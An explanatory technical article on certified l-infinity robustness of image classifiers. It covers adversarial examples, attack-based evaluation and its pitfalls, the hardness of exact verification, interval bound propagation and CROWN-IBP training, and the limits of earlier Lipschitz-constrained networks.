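# Certified ℓ∞ robustness with distance-based neural networks

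## What an ℓ∞ robustness certificate proves

An ℓ∞-distance net (ℓ∞ is read "ell-infinity") is a neural network for classification whose neurons measure the distance between their input and a stored vector, instead of taking a weighted sum as in most networks. It is designed to be provably robust. One run of the network on an image produces a predicted class and a proof, called a robustness certificate, that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the prediction. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) introduced the distance neuron because such certificates are hard to get for ordinary networks.

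An image classifier computes a score for every class from an image's pixel values and predicts the class with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the groups of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy with independently finding that a deliberate change to the input can flip the prediction. Szegedy's group showed that for deep networks the change can be too small for a person to see, and called the altered image an adversarial example. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers under attack, lists an ordinary network that correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered test photographs, but 0.0% when an attacker can shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of its range. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtly altered images made with techniques about ten years old can also mislead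 current commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Perturbations, radii and margins

Image files store each colour value of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1. Write the image as a vector x and the change as a vector δ. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value,

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|,

and an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε is a change in which no single value moves by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, a stored value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. The limit applies to each value separately, and all of them may move at once. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even if we count only whole-number steps there are up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions of it, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can check them one at a time.

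The robust radius of a classifier f on an image x with correct class y is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction:

R(f; x, y) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖∞ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) } if f(x) = y, and 0 if f(x) ≠ y.

A certified radius is a proven lower bound on R, the ℓ∞ distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. If R is 10/255, a certified radius of 3/255 is valid, though weak, and no sound method can return 12/255.

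To get such a bound one needs to know how much room there is in the scores and how fast the scores can change. The room is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For the speed, mathematicians use the Lipschitz condition. A function g is λ-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm if

‖g(z₁) − g(z₂)‖∞ ≤ λ ‖z₁ − z₂‖∞ for all z₁ and z₂.

For instance, the function g(z) = 3z is 3-Lipschitz. A 1-Lipschitz function never changes by more than its input does, so if a classifier's scores are 1-Lipschitz, an attacker needs a large perturbation to close a wide margin. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026), so stacking any number of 1-Lipschitz layers gives a 1-Lipschitz network.

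Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary feed-forward networks are Lipschitz too, but their Lipschitz constant is unknown after training. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually much larger than the true constant, which makes the certified radius tiny.

### Three accuracies

Papers in this field report up to three figures for a trained network, all as shares of the same test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. PGD accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. PGD starts from a random point within ε of the image and repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest.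 After each step, it clips the result so that no value has moved by more than ε from the original image. Zhang and colleagues used 20 steps.

What everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share of images with a robust radius above ε. The two measurable figures enclose it:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ PGD accuracy.

The left side holds because a proof may fail for an image that is safe, and the right side holds because an attack may miss an existing adversarial example. Sometimes the two bounds are close. RobustBench includes a small network from 2020 for which 32.24% of images have a proof at ε = 8/255 and 32.64% remain correctly classified under AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of four attacks. On a test set of 10,000 images, that leaves 40 that are neither proven safe nor successfully attacked.

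A network's certified accuracy can also be far below its accuracy under attack. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a common benchmark for provably robust training, reports a network trained on PGD's adversarial examples that kept 35.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ε. Its certified accuracy was about zero, since the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten. The network may well be robust on a third of its inputs, even though the verifier could not prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier is trivial to certify because the distance to its decision boundary has a formula, but if its margins are small, the certificates cover only small perturbations.

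### Why surviving an attack proves little

For some years, most work on defences relied on accuracy under attack, which often proved misleading. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. PGD needs a usable gradient. If a defence adds a non-differentiable cleaning step in front of the classifier, the gradient vanishes or points in a useless direction, so PGD fails even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues made the attack work again by running the cleaning step normally on the forward pass and treating it as the identity function when computing gradients. With this and two related techniques, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven had reported results on CIFAR-10,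 a standard set of small photographs, and those four, used on their own, kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under the new attacks.

Published defences kept failing even after researchers began testing them more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more, though most of the inventors had known of the earlier failures and had tried to design attacks against their own methods. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one were less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is now the usual test, but it can also overestimate robustness. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, then fell to 73.10%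 and lost first place on RobustBench when it was tested with an attack adapted to its extra operation.

Some defences tested by attacks hold up. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated by PGD, withstood scrutiny by Athalye and colleagues in 2018 and still leads the leaderboard. But as they point out, one successful attack is enough to break a defence, so the defender has to show that none can succeed. Failed attacks can't prove this, however many there are.

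### Why nobody computes the exact radius

The ideal certificate would be the robust radius itself, but this is hard to compute for ordinary networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that for networks with the ReLU activation, max(0, z), deciding whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given range is NP-complete. This means it is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check, and no known algorithm solves all such problems in reasonable time.

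Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. In the problem 3-SAT one has a list of n clauses, each joining three statements by "or", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Give the network one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false, and compute "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Add up the y's. The sum reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula, so anyone who could quickly find out whether the network's output can reach n could quickly solve 3-SAT.

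A network's inputs are continuous, and setting them all to 0.5 makes every clause come out as 1, whatever the formula. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues added a small circuit for each input that computes max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) for a tiny constant c, and required its output to lie between 0 and c. This doesn't rule out x = 0.5, because the circuit outputs 0 there, which the rule allows. Requiring the output to equal c does work, because only x = 0 and x = 1 produce that value within the range from 0 to 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this part of the proof and another gap in it, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

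The box of all inputs between 0 and 1 is the set of ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 1/2 around the point with every coordinate at 0.5, so whether the output can cross a threshold on this box is a question about the margin under those perturbations. Finding a harmful perturbation corresponds to finding a satisfying assignment. A certificate must prove that no harmful perturbation exists, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that deciding this is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

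Later work rules out most ways of avoiding this hardness. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of roughly ln n of the true radius in a network of n neurons when perturbations are measured in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of its input space, so one can verify it by checking every region. With d inputs, L layers and n neurons per hidden layer, this takes time on the order of n^((L−1)d). In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that essentially no faster method works in general, under a standard conjecture about 3-SAT. They also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, in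 the ℓ∞ norm as in the others, so measuring the constant after training does not avoid the problem.

All of this concerns the worst case. Particular networks can be much easier to verify, and exact verifiers finish on some small ones. Katz and colleagues tested a network for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs. For one input, the proof took six seconds at a radius of 0.01 and just over four hours at 0.1. Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017, mainly through branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. But they still work well only on suitable networks, as the ten unproved images in Mao and colleagues' benchmark show. In response, some researchers train ordinary networks until easily computed bounds, such as intervals passed from layer to layer, are good enough. Others build networks whose Lipschitz constant is known before training starts, such as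 those made of distance neurons.

### Datasets and usual radii

Comparisons between methods use a handful of image collections, each with a customary ε.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Usual ε | Largest change on the 0–255 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 28×28, greyscale | 10 | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs, 32×32, colour | 10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 2 and 8 |
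| TinyImageNet | photographs, 64×64, colour | 200 | 1/255 | 1 |
| 64×64 ImageNet | photographs, 64×64, colour | 1,000 | 1/255 | 1 |

The MNIST radius of 0.3 is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so dark pixels stay darker than light ones after a shift of that size. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 dates back to the work that established PGD training. Larger datasets conventionally use 1/255, a single step of the pixel scale, presumably because provable accuracy is low even at that radius. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet.

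A certified accuracy is meaningful only with its ε. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the same training method reached 64.41% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255. The accuracy lost in exchange for a proof is easiest to see at the larger radius, where *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a network with 53.49% clean accuracy, 36.46% under attack and 35.60% certified. The best network on RobustBench, which comes without a proof, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. The best ordinary classifier listed in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) classifies 99.5% of unaltered images correctly.

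### What a certificate leaves out

An ℓ∞ certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from attacks not yet invented, but nothing outside it. At ε = 8/255, it doesn't cover brightening a whole photograph by 9/255, turning one pixel from black to white, or shifting the image sideways by a pixel, which changes the values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255. A perturbation's Euclidean length is never smaller than its largest entry, so a certificate at 8/255 also covers Euclidean perturbations up to 8/255, or about 0.03, but the usual Euclidean test on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations up to 0.5.

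Evidence from networks trained against attacks suggests that one kind of robustness doesn't carry over well to others. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only against ℓ∞ perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations measured in other ways. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found that accuracy under the worst attack fell below random guessing.

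A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, which Brau and colleagues stress is different from its being correct. A network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog can come with a proof that it will do the same for every nearby image. A misclassified test image has robust radius 0 by definition, so it counts against certified accuracy, but once the network is deployed there are no labels to check its predictions against. A network with 53.49% clean accuracy misclassifies nearly half of images like those in the test set even without an attack, and a certified radius doesn't reveal which ones.

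## Interval bounds for ordinary networks, up to 2021

The method that needs the least computation to certify an ordinary network is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could take under any allowed perturbation. On a network trained in the usual way, the intervals soon become too wide to prove anything. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed how to train networks whose intervals stay narrow in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Most of the progress on ordinary networks at large ℓ∞ radii between then and 2021 came from refining their method.

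### How intervals pass through a network

If the i-th value of an image is xᵢ, the first layer receives the interval [xᵢ − ε, xᵢ + ε]. It is convenient to store an interval as a centre μ and a half-width r, which here are xᵢ and ε. A layer that computes Wx + b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The centre goes through the layer like any other input. The half-width assumes the worst about all inputs at once. If a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ and both inputs can move by 0.1, its output can move by 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, because x₁ may rise while x₂ falls. ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so one simply applies it to both ends of the interval, μ − r and μ + r. For example, [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2]. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

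An image has a certificate if the lower end of the correct class's score lies above the upper ends of all the other scores. Gowal and colleagues found that subtracting the last layer's weights first and bounding the margin directly gives tighter bounds than computing an interval for each score. Suppose the last hidden neuron h lies in [1, 2], the correct class has the score 3h and its only rival has 2h. The score intervals [3, 6] and [2, 4] overlap, so they give no certificate. But the margin is 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1, so the image is certified.

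Deeper inside the network, the same kind of looseness is harder to remove. Take the function |x|, which a small network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and let x range over [−1, 1]. The true range of |x| is [0, 1]. IBP proceeds as follows:

1. The first layer computes x and −x. Both have centre 0 and half-width 1, so both intervals are [−1, 1].
2. ReLU turns each of them into [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5.
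3. The second layer adds the two neurons. The centre is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the half-width is also 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the result is [0, 2].

The upper bound of 2 is twice the true maximum of 1. The output could reach 2 only if both hidden neurons equaled 1, which would require x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time. IBP misses this because it bounds each neuron separately and doesn't track that both depend on the same x. The bound is still valid, since |x| stays within [0, 2], but it is too loose to prove that |x| < 1.5. Branch and bound would fix this by running IBP on [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately. On each half, one of the two neurons is always 0, so IBP returns exactly [0, 1]. But a real network has thousands of such neurons, and the number of cases can double with each one.

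### From bounds to a training loss

Gowal and colleagues made the intervals part of the training objective. For each training image they build a set of worst-case scores ẑ, with the correct class at the lower end of its interval and every other class at its upper end. They then apply cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, to both the ordinary scores z and the worst-case scores:

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y).

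No perturbation of size ε can produce a higher loss than ℓ(ẑ, y), so reducing this term also limits the true worst-case loss. Training on PGD's adversarial examples gives no such guarantee. The weight κ starts at 1, which is ordinary training, and falls to 1/2 or 0.

The radius ε has to start at 0 and rise slowly to its target. When Gowal and colleagues left out this schedule on MNIST at ε = 0.4, no network got above 11.35% accuracy, which is what one scores by calling every digit a 1. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, worked out why. Before training, the weights are random numbers of both signs. An ordinary value in the network is a sum of positive and negative terms that largely cancel. A half-width is a sum of positive terms only, so nothing cancels. From one layer to the next, the average interval width grows by a factor of

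(n/2) · E|W|,

where n is the number of inputs per neuron and E|W| is the average absolute weight. The ½ is there because ReLU cuts off half the width on average. With a common default for the initial weights, known as Xavier initialization, the factor is √n/4. One layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs per neuron, which makes its intervals about 45 times wider than those it receives, and the factors of successive layers multiply. At full ε, the worst-case scores of an untrained network are therefore enormous and have little to do with the image. At a tiny ε they are close to the ordinary scores, and training can narrow the intervals while ε grows.

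Networks trained with interval bounds adapt so that the bounds become tighter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of test images for Gowal and colleagues' best network, and an exact verifier with a limit of ten minutes per image raised that only to 32.04%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where intervals certified 44.12% and the exact verifier 50.02%.

IBP's other advantage was speed, which made larger networks practical to train. On a small MNIST network, one epoch (a single pass through the training images) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with PGD training, and two minutes with the tighter bounds then in use. Gowal and colleagues also trained the first network with a meaningful certified accuracy on 64×64 ImageNet, 6.13% at ε = 1/255, a figure that had more than doubled by 2026.

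### CROWN-IBP

The tighter bounds go back to *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017). They use two straight lines per neuron instead of two numbers. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is never above the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and never below the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. Substituting these lines backward through the network gives bounds on the output that are linear in the network's input.

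Linear bounds give the exact range of |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], which IBP overestimates. The upper lines for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which sum to 1 because x cancels. With α = 0, the lower lines sum to 0, so the range is [0, 1].

Such lines need l and u for every hidden neuron. CROWN, a widely used method from 2018, computes each of these bounds with a separate backward calculation, which makes it far too slow for training large networks. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined CROWN with IBP in a method called CROWN-IBP. It computes l and u for all hidden neurons with a forward pass of IBP, then runs a single backward pass with linear bounds from the margins to the input. The backward pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary run per class, so about ten runs on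 CIFAR-10.

They trained on a mixture of the two lower bounds on the margin,

m = (1 − β) · m(IBP) + β · m(CROWN-IBP).

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also valid, so the loss still covers the worst case. At 8/255, β falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so the linear bounds steady early training, when the intervals are loosest, and training ends on pure IBP. This gave 33.06% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.19% when Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran plain IBP themselves. Gowal and colleagues had published 31.56% for IBP with an added PGD loss; without that loss, their network had 26.48%. At 2/255, Zhang, Chen and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training and certified 53.97%.

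In 2020, Kaidi Xu's group changed CROWN-IBP so that its computation no longer grew with the number of classes, and reached 33.38% certified accuracy at 8/255 after 2,000 epochs.

### COLT: attacks inside the bounds

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced convex layerwise adversarial training (COLT), which runs a PGD-like attack on the hidden layers as well as on the image. COLT starts with ordinary adversarial training. It then freezes the first layer and computes a region that contains everything this layer can output under the allowed perturbations. The attack searches this region for the point with the highest loss, and the remaining layers are trained on the points it finds. The procedure then freezes the next layer and repeats. The regions are zonotopes, which are cubes transformed by a linear map and then shifted.

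Some points in such a region don't correspond to any real input. In the |x| example, the zonotope for the two hidden neurons contains (½, ½), though one of them is always 0. A verifier that uses the zonotope can't exclude this point, so the later layers have to handle it correctly for the proof to succeed. COLT trains these layers on points in the region that they handle incorrectly.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified and 78.4% clean accuracy, compared with 54.0% and 71.5% for the best competing results. The CTBENCH network of 2024 certifies only about four points more at that radius. But at 8/255, COLT certified only 27.5%, less than plain IBP, probably partly because larger perturbations give larger regions with more unreal points in them. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong attacks are easy to find in a loose region, and that training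 against them doesn't by itself make the region tighter. COLT relies on additional penalty terms to tighten it.

### Shorter training

Much of the success of IBP and CROWN-IBP depended on very long training schedules, typically 2,000 to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Shi and colleagues traced the need for long schedules to exploding intervals, and drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. For this distribution E|W| is 2/n, so the growth factor (n/2) · E|W| is 1 and the intervals keep their average width from layer to layer.

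Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training tends to switch neurons off, and that it switches off more of them when ε rises quickly. If the upper end of a ReLU's input interval is below 0, its output is 0 for every allowed perturbation. The output interval then has no width, which makes the bound tight, but the neuron can't help tell classes apart. To counter this, they used batch normalization after every layer, which recentres and rescales the layer's values using averages over a batch of images. Earlier IBP networks had used it in only some layers or not at all. They also added two penalty terms while ε rises, which keep the intervals from widening and balance the neurons that are always on against those that are always off.

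With 160 epochs of training, their best network certified 34.97% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the average over five runs was 34.42%. Training took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card, while they estimate that Xu's version of CROWN-IBP takes 14.5 hours on four.

Most of the gain came from the normalization. Plain IBP on the same schedule certified 30.57% without normalization and 32.99% with it in every layer. The other changes together added about 1.4 points. Adding the new initial weights to the normalized network without the penalty terms lowered the average to 32.37%.

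On TinyImageNet at 1/255, 80 epochs of training gave 17.64% certified accuracy, compared with the previous best of 15.86% after 800 epochs. Later methods combine interval bounds with attacks, and one from *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 22%.

### Why looser bounds train better

In practice, training with the loosest bound gives the highest certified accuracy, even though a tighter bound would seem to provide a better training signal. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bound in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. To measure the tightness of each bound, they used it to try to certify the MNIST test images at 100 different radii on a normally trained network, then computed the area under the resulting curve. They measured certified accuracy on networks trained and verified with the same bound.

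| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's method, encloses an uncertain ReLU between two parallel lines. hBox uses exact linear expressions for ReLUs that are certainly on or off and intervals for the rest. This makes it provably tighter than IBP, so for any given weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies, and possibly more. The best possible weights for hBox are therefore at least as good as the best possible weights for IBP. hBox still does worse than IBP in the table, so the cause must be the search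 for the weights.

That search is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. It works best when the loss changes smoothly. Jovanović and colleagues identified two ways in which tighter bounds make it less effective.

CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous in the network's weights. For a ReLU whose input z lies in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, CROWN uses the constant 0 as the lower bound if |l| ≥ u and the line z otherwise. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. The ReLU's input then lies in [w − 1, w + 1]. For w just below 0, CROWN uses the constant 0, so the lower bound on the output is 1. For w just above 0, it uses the line z, whose lowest value is w − 1, so the lower bound on the output is w. The bound therefore drops by 1 as w passes 0, and the gradient on neither side reflects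 this drop. IBP gives a lower bound of 1 on both sides.

CROWN is usually tighter than IBP, but the same example shows that it isn't always. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had seen this in practice on one of their IBP-trained CIFAR-10 networks, where IBP certified 26.66% of images at 8/255 and CROWN only 17.32%.

The other problem is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. The upper line of an uncertain ReLU has slope u/(u − l), where l and u also depend on the weights, so each layer puts fractions inside fractions. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights along the gradient and studied the final bounds as a function of the distance moved. This function is piecewise linear for IBP, but for DeepZ and CROWN it is a ratio of polynomials. In the worst case, the degree can reach 60,000 in a network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons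 per layer. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

Looser bounds do not in themselves help training. When Jovanović and colleagues widened every IBP interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, certified accuracy on MNIST fell steadily, from 85.4% with a slight widening to 13.4% with the largest. They also tried widening by an amount that jumps as the weights change, which always gives tighter bounds than the smooth, fixed widening. At a medium widening, the extra tightness raised certified accuracy from 73.4% to 78.3% when there were few jumps, but with a great many jumps the discontinuities outweighed this benefit and accuracy averaged 24.9%.

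This is good evidence that smoothness matters, but it doesn't let us predict which bound will perform best. In the table, CROWN has both defects and still does slightly better than DeepZ on MNIST. On one of the six combinations of dataset and network tested, the CROWN-IBP bounds slightly beat IBP, by 41.1% to 40.4%. The networks were small, with three to five layers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had suggested another, compatible explanation, that linear bounds force the weights to stay too small. Jovanović and colleagues built variants to repair one defect or the other, but none outperformed IBP, because each repair tended to damage something else.

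Their account does explain why CROWN-IBP works when β falls to 0. The tight bounds guide training at the start, and the smooth ones guide the rest. Intervals also allow good networks in principle. Maximilian Baader's group proved in 2020 that networks which IBP can certify can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, although a theorem from late 2021 limits what intervals can prove.

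### The record on CIFAR-10 in 2021

These are the main results for ordinary networks at ε = 8/255.

| Method | Year | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP with an added PGD loss (Gowal and colleagues) | 2018 | 49.49% | 31.56% |
| IBP (run by Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | 2019 | 41.57% | 29.19% |
| CROWN-IBP (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | 2019 | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| COLT (Balunovic and Vechev) | 2020 | 51.7% | 27.5% |
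| CROWN-IBP, faster version (Xu's group) | 2020 | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| IBP with short schedule (Shi and colleagues) | 2021 | 48.94% | 34.97% |

A better verifier would hardly have improved the CROWN-IBP result. The network with 33.06% certified accuracy had a PGD accuracy of 34.58%, so at most 1.52 points were left to prove. The networks themselves were weak compared with an adversarially trained network cited by Gowal and colleagues, which had 87.30% clean and 47.04% PGD accuracy, though nobody had proved its robustness.

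Keeping the intervals narrow greatly limits what a network can learn. Every non-zero weight widens the intervals, whatever its sign, and Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their trained networks were mostly zeros. They concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity and recommended larger networks to compensate. Later training methods recovered some clean accuracy but improved certified accuracy little. The network trained by adversarial distillation in 2026 gained 4.5 points of clean accuracy over Shi and colleagues' best, but only 0.6 points of certified accuracy.

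## Why earlier Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing gave weak ℓ∞ guarantees

Interval methods have to compute new bounds for every image. A known Lipschitz constant avoids this because it holds for all images, and the certified radius follows from it and the network's scores. Before 2021, researchers mainly tried to obtain such a constant by limiting the weights of every layer or by averaging a classifier's predictions over random noise. Both approaches gave useful certificates for perturbations of limited Euclidean length, but mostly poor ones for ℓ∞ perturbations.

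### What the constraint demands of the weights

Suppose a network's scores are L-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. A perturbation of size ε can lower the correct class's score by at most Lε and raise a rival's score by at most Lε, so the margin shrinks by at most 2Lε. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

ε < margin / (2L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the certified radius is 0.1. Multiplying all scores by ten doesn't change the radius, since it multiplies both the margin and L by ten.

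The usual way to guarantee L = 1 is to make every layer 1-Lipschitz, which ReLU already is. If each input can move by up to ε, a weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b changes most when every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which changes the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). So the absolute weights of every neuron must sum to at most 1. In IBP, the widest interval leaving such a layer is no wider than the widest interval entering it.

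The condition is severe for neurons with many inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the average absolute weight can't exceed 0.001. If only the Euclidean length of the weight vector had to be at most 1, all 1,000 weights could be as large as 1/√1000, or about 0.032.

### ReLU networks and the absolute value

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that ReLU networks cannot represent even |x|, a 1-Lipschitz function, when the product of their layers' Lipschitz constants is limited to 1. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|. Its first layer has weights 1 and −1, so that layer's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is 1. Its second layer adds the two outputs, so its constant is 2. The product is 2, twice the true constant, which halves every certified radius.

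No other ReLU network does better. To prove this, Huster and colleagues took a function of one variable and added up the total change in its slope from left to right and the absolute slopes at the two ends. Call the result I. Three facts suffice:

1. A straight line with slope 1 has I = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.
2. For a weighted sum of functions, I is at most the sum of their I's, each multiplied by the absolute weight.
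3. Applying ReLU never increases I.

If the product of a network's layer Lipschitz constants is k, then I is at most 2k. The slope of |x| changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has absolute value 1 at each end, so I = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag that switches m times between these slopes has I = 2m + 2, so k must be at least m + 1, even though the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1.

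The looseness comes from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. Huster and colleagues also examined a method that bounds two layers jointly by considering which ReLUs are on or off. For the |x| network, every combination gives a slope of 1, −1 or 0, so this bound is exactly 1. The method also gave better certificates on MNIST, but its bound is still loose for other functions, and they tested it only on networks with one hidden layer.

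Robust Lipschitz classifiers exist for real images. For 95% of images, the nearest image of a different class is at least 0.98 away in the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST and 0.392 away on CIFAR-10. Huster and colleagues constructed a function from the distances to stored images that certifies a radius of half these distances, which is 0.49 on MNIST and about 50/255 on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that it would probably do badly on new images, but it shows that the Lipschitz condition itself allows much larger radii than anyone had certified.

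### Shrinking gradients and sorting

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) traced the weakness of ReLU to its effect on gradients. A function that changes as fast as the Lipschitz constraint permits has a gradient of norm 1. Backpropagation computes this gradient layer by layer, and a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase its norm. ReLU passes on the gradient of an active neuron and sets that of an inactive one to zero. The gradient can therefore have norm 1 everywhere only if every neuron that affects the output is always active, which makes the network linear.

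They proved this for weights with a Euclidean constraint and any 1-Lipschitz activation that, like ReLU, acts on one neuron at a time and never decreases. The effect also appeared in training. Among MNIST networks allowed a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 10, the ReLU network reached only about 8. Under tighter constraints, up to 10% of the ReLU neurons were active on every training image, so they behaved linearly on that data.

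The remedy, GroupSort, divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, (3, −1, 5, 2) becomes (−1, 3, 2, 5). If no value moves by more than ε, no entry of the sorted list does either, so sorting is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Sorting only rearranges values, so it rearranges the gradient without shrinking it. A network can now compute |x| with two layers that both satisfy the constraint. The first computes x and −x, GroupSort sorts them, and the second gives the larger one a weight of 1 and the smaller one a weight of 0.

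Sorting in groups of two, called MaxMin, takes less compute than sorting larger groups and can run as fast as ReLU. Anil and colleagues proved that MaxMin networks under the ℓ∞ constraint can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The main step is to run two networks side by side and apply MaxMin to their outputs, which gives the larger and the smaller of the two. Combining enough simple functions this way can approximate the target as closely as desired.

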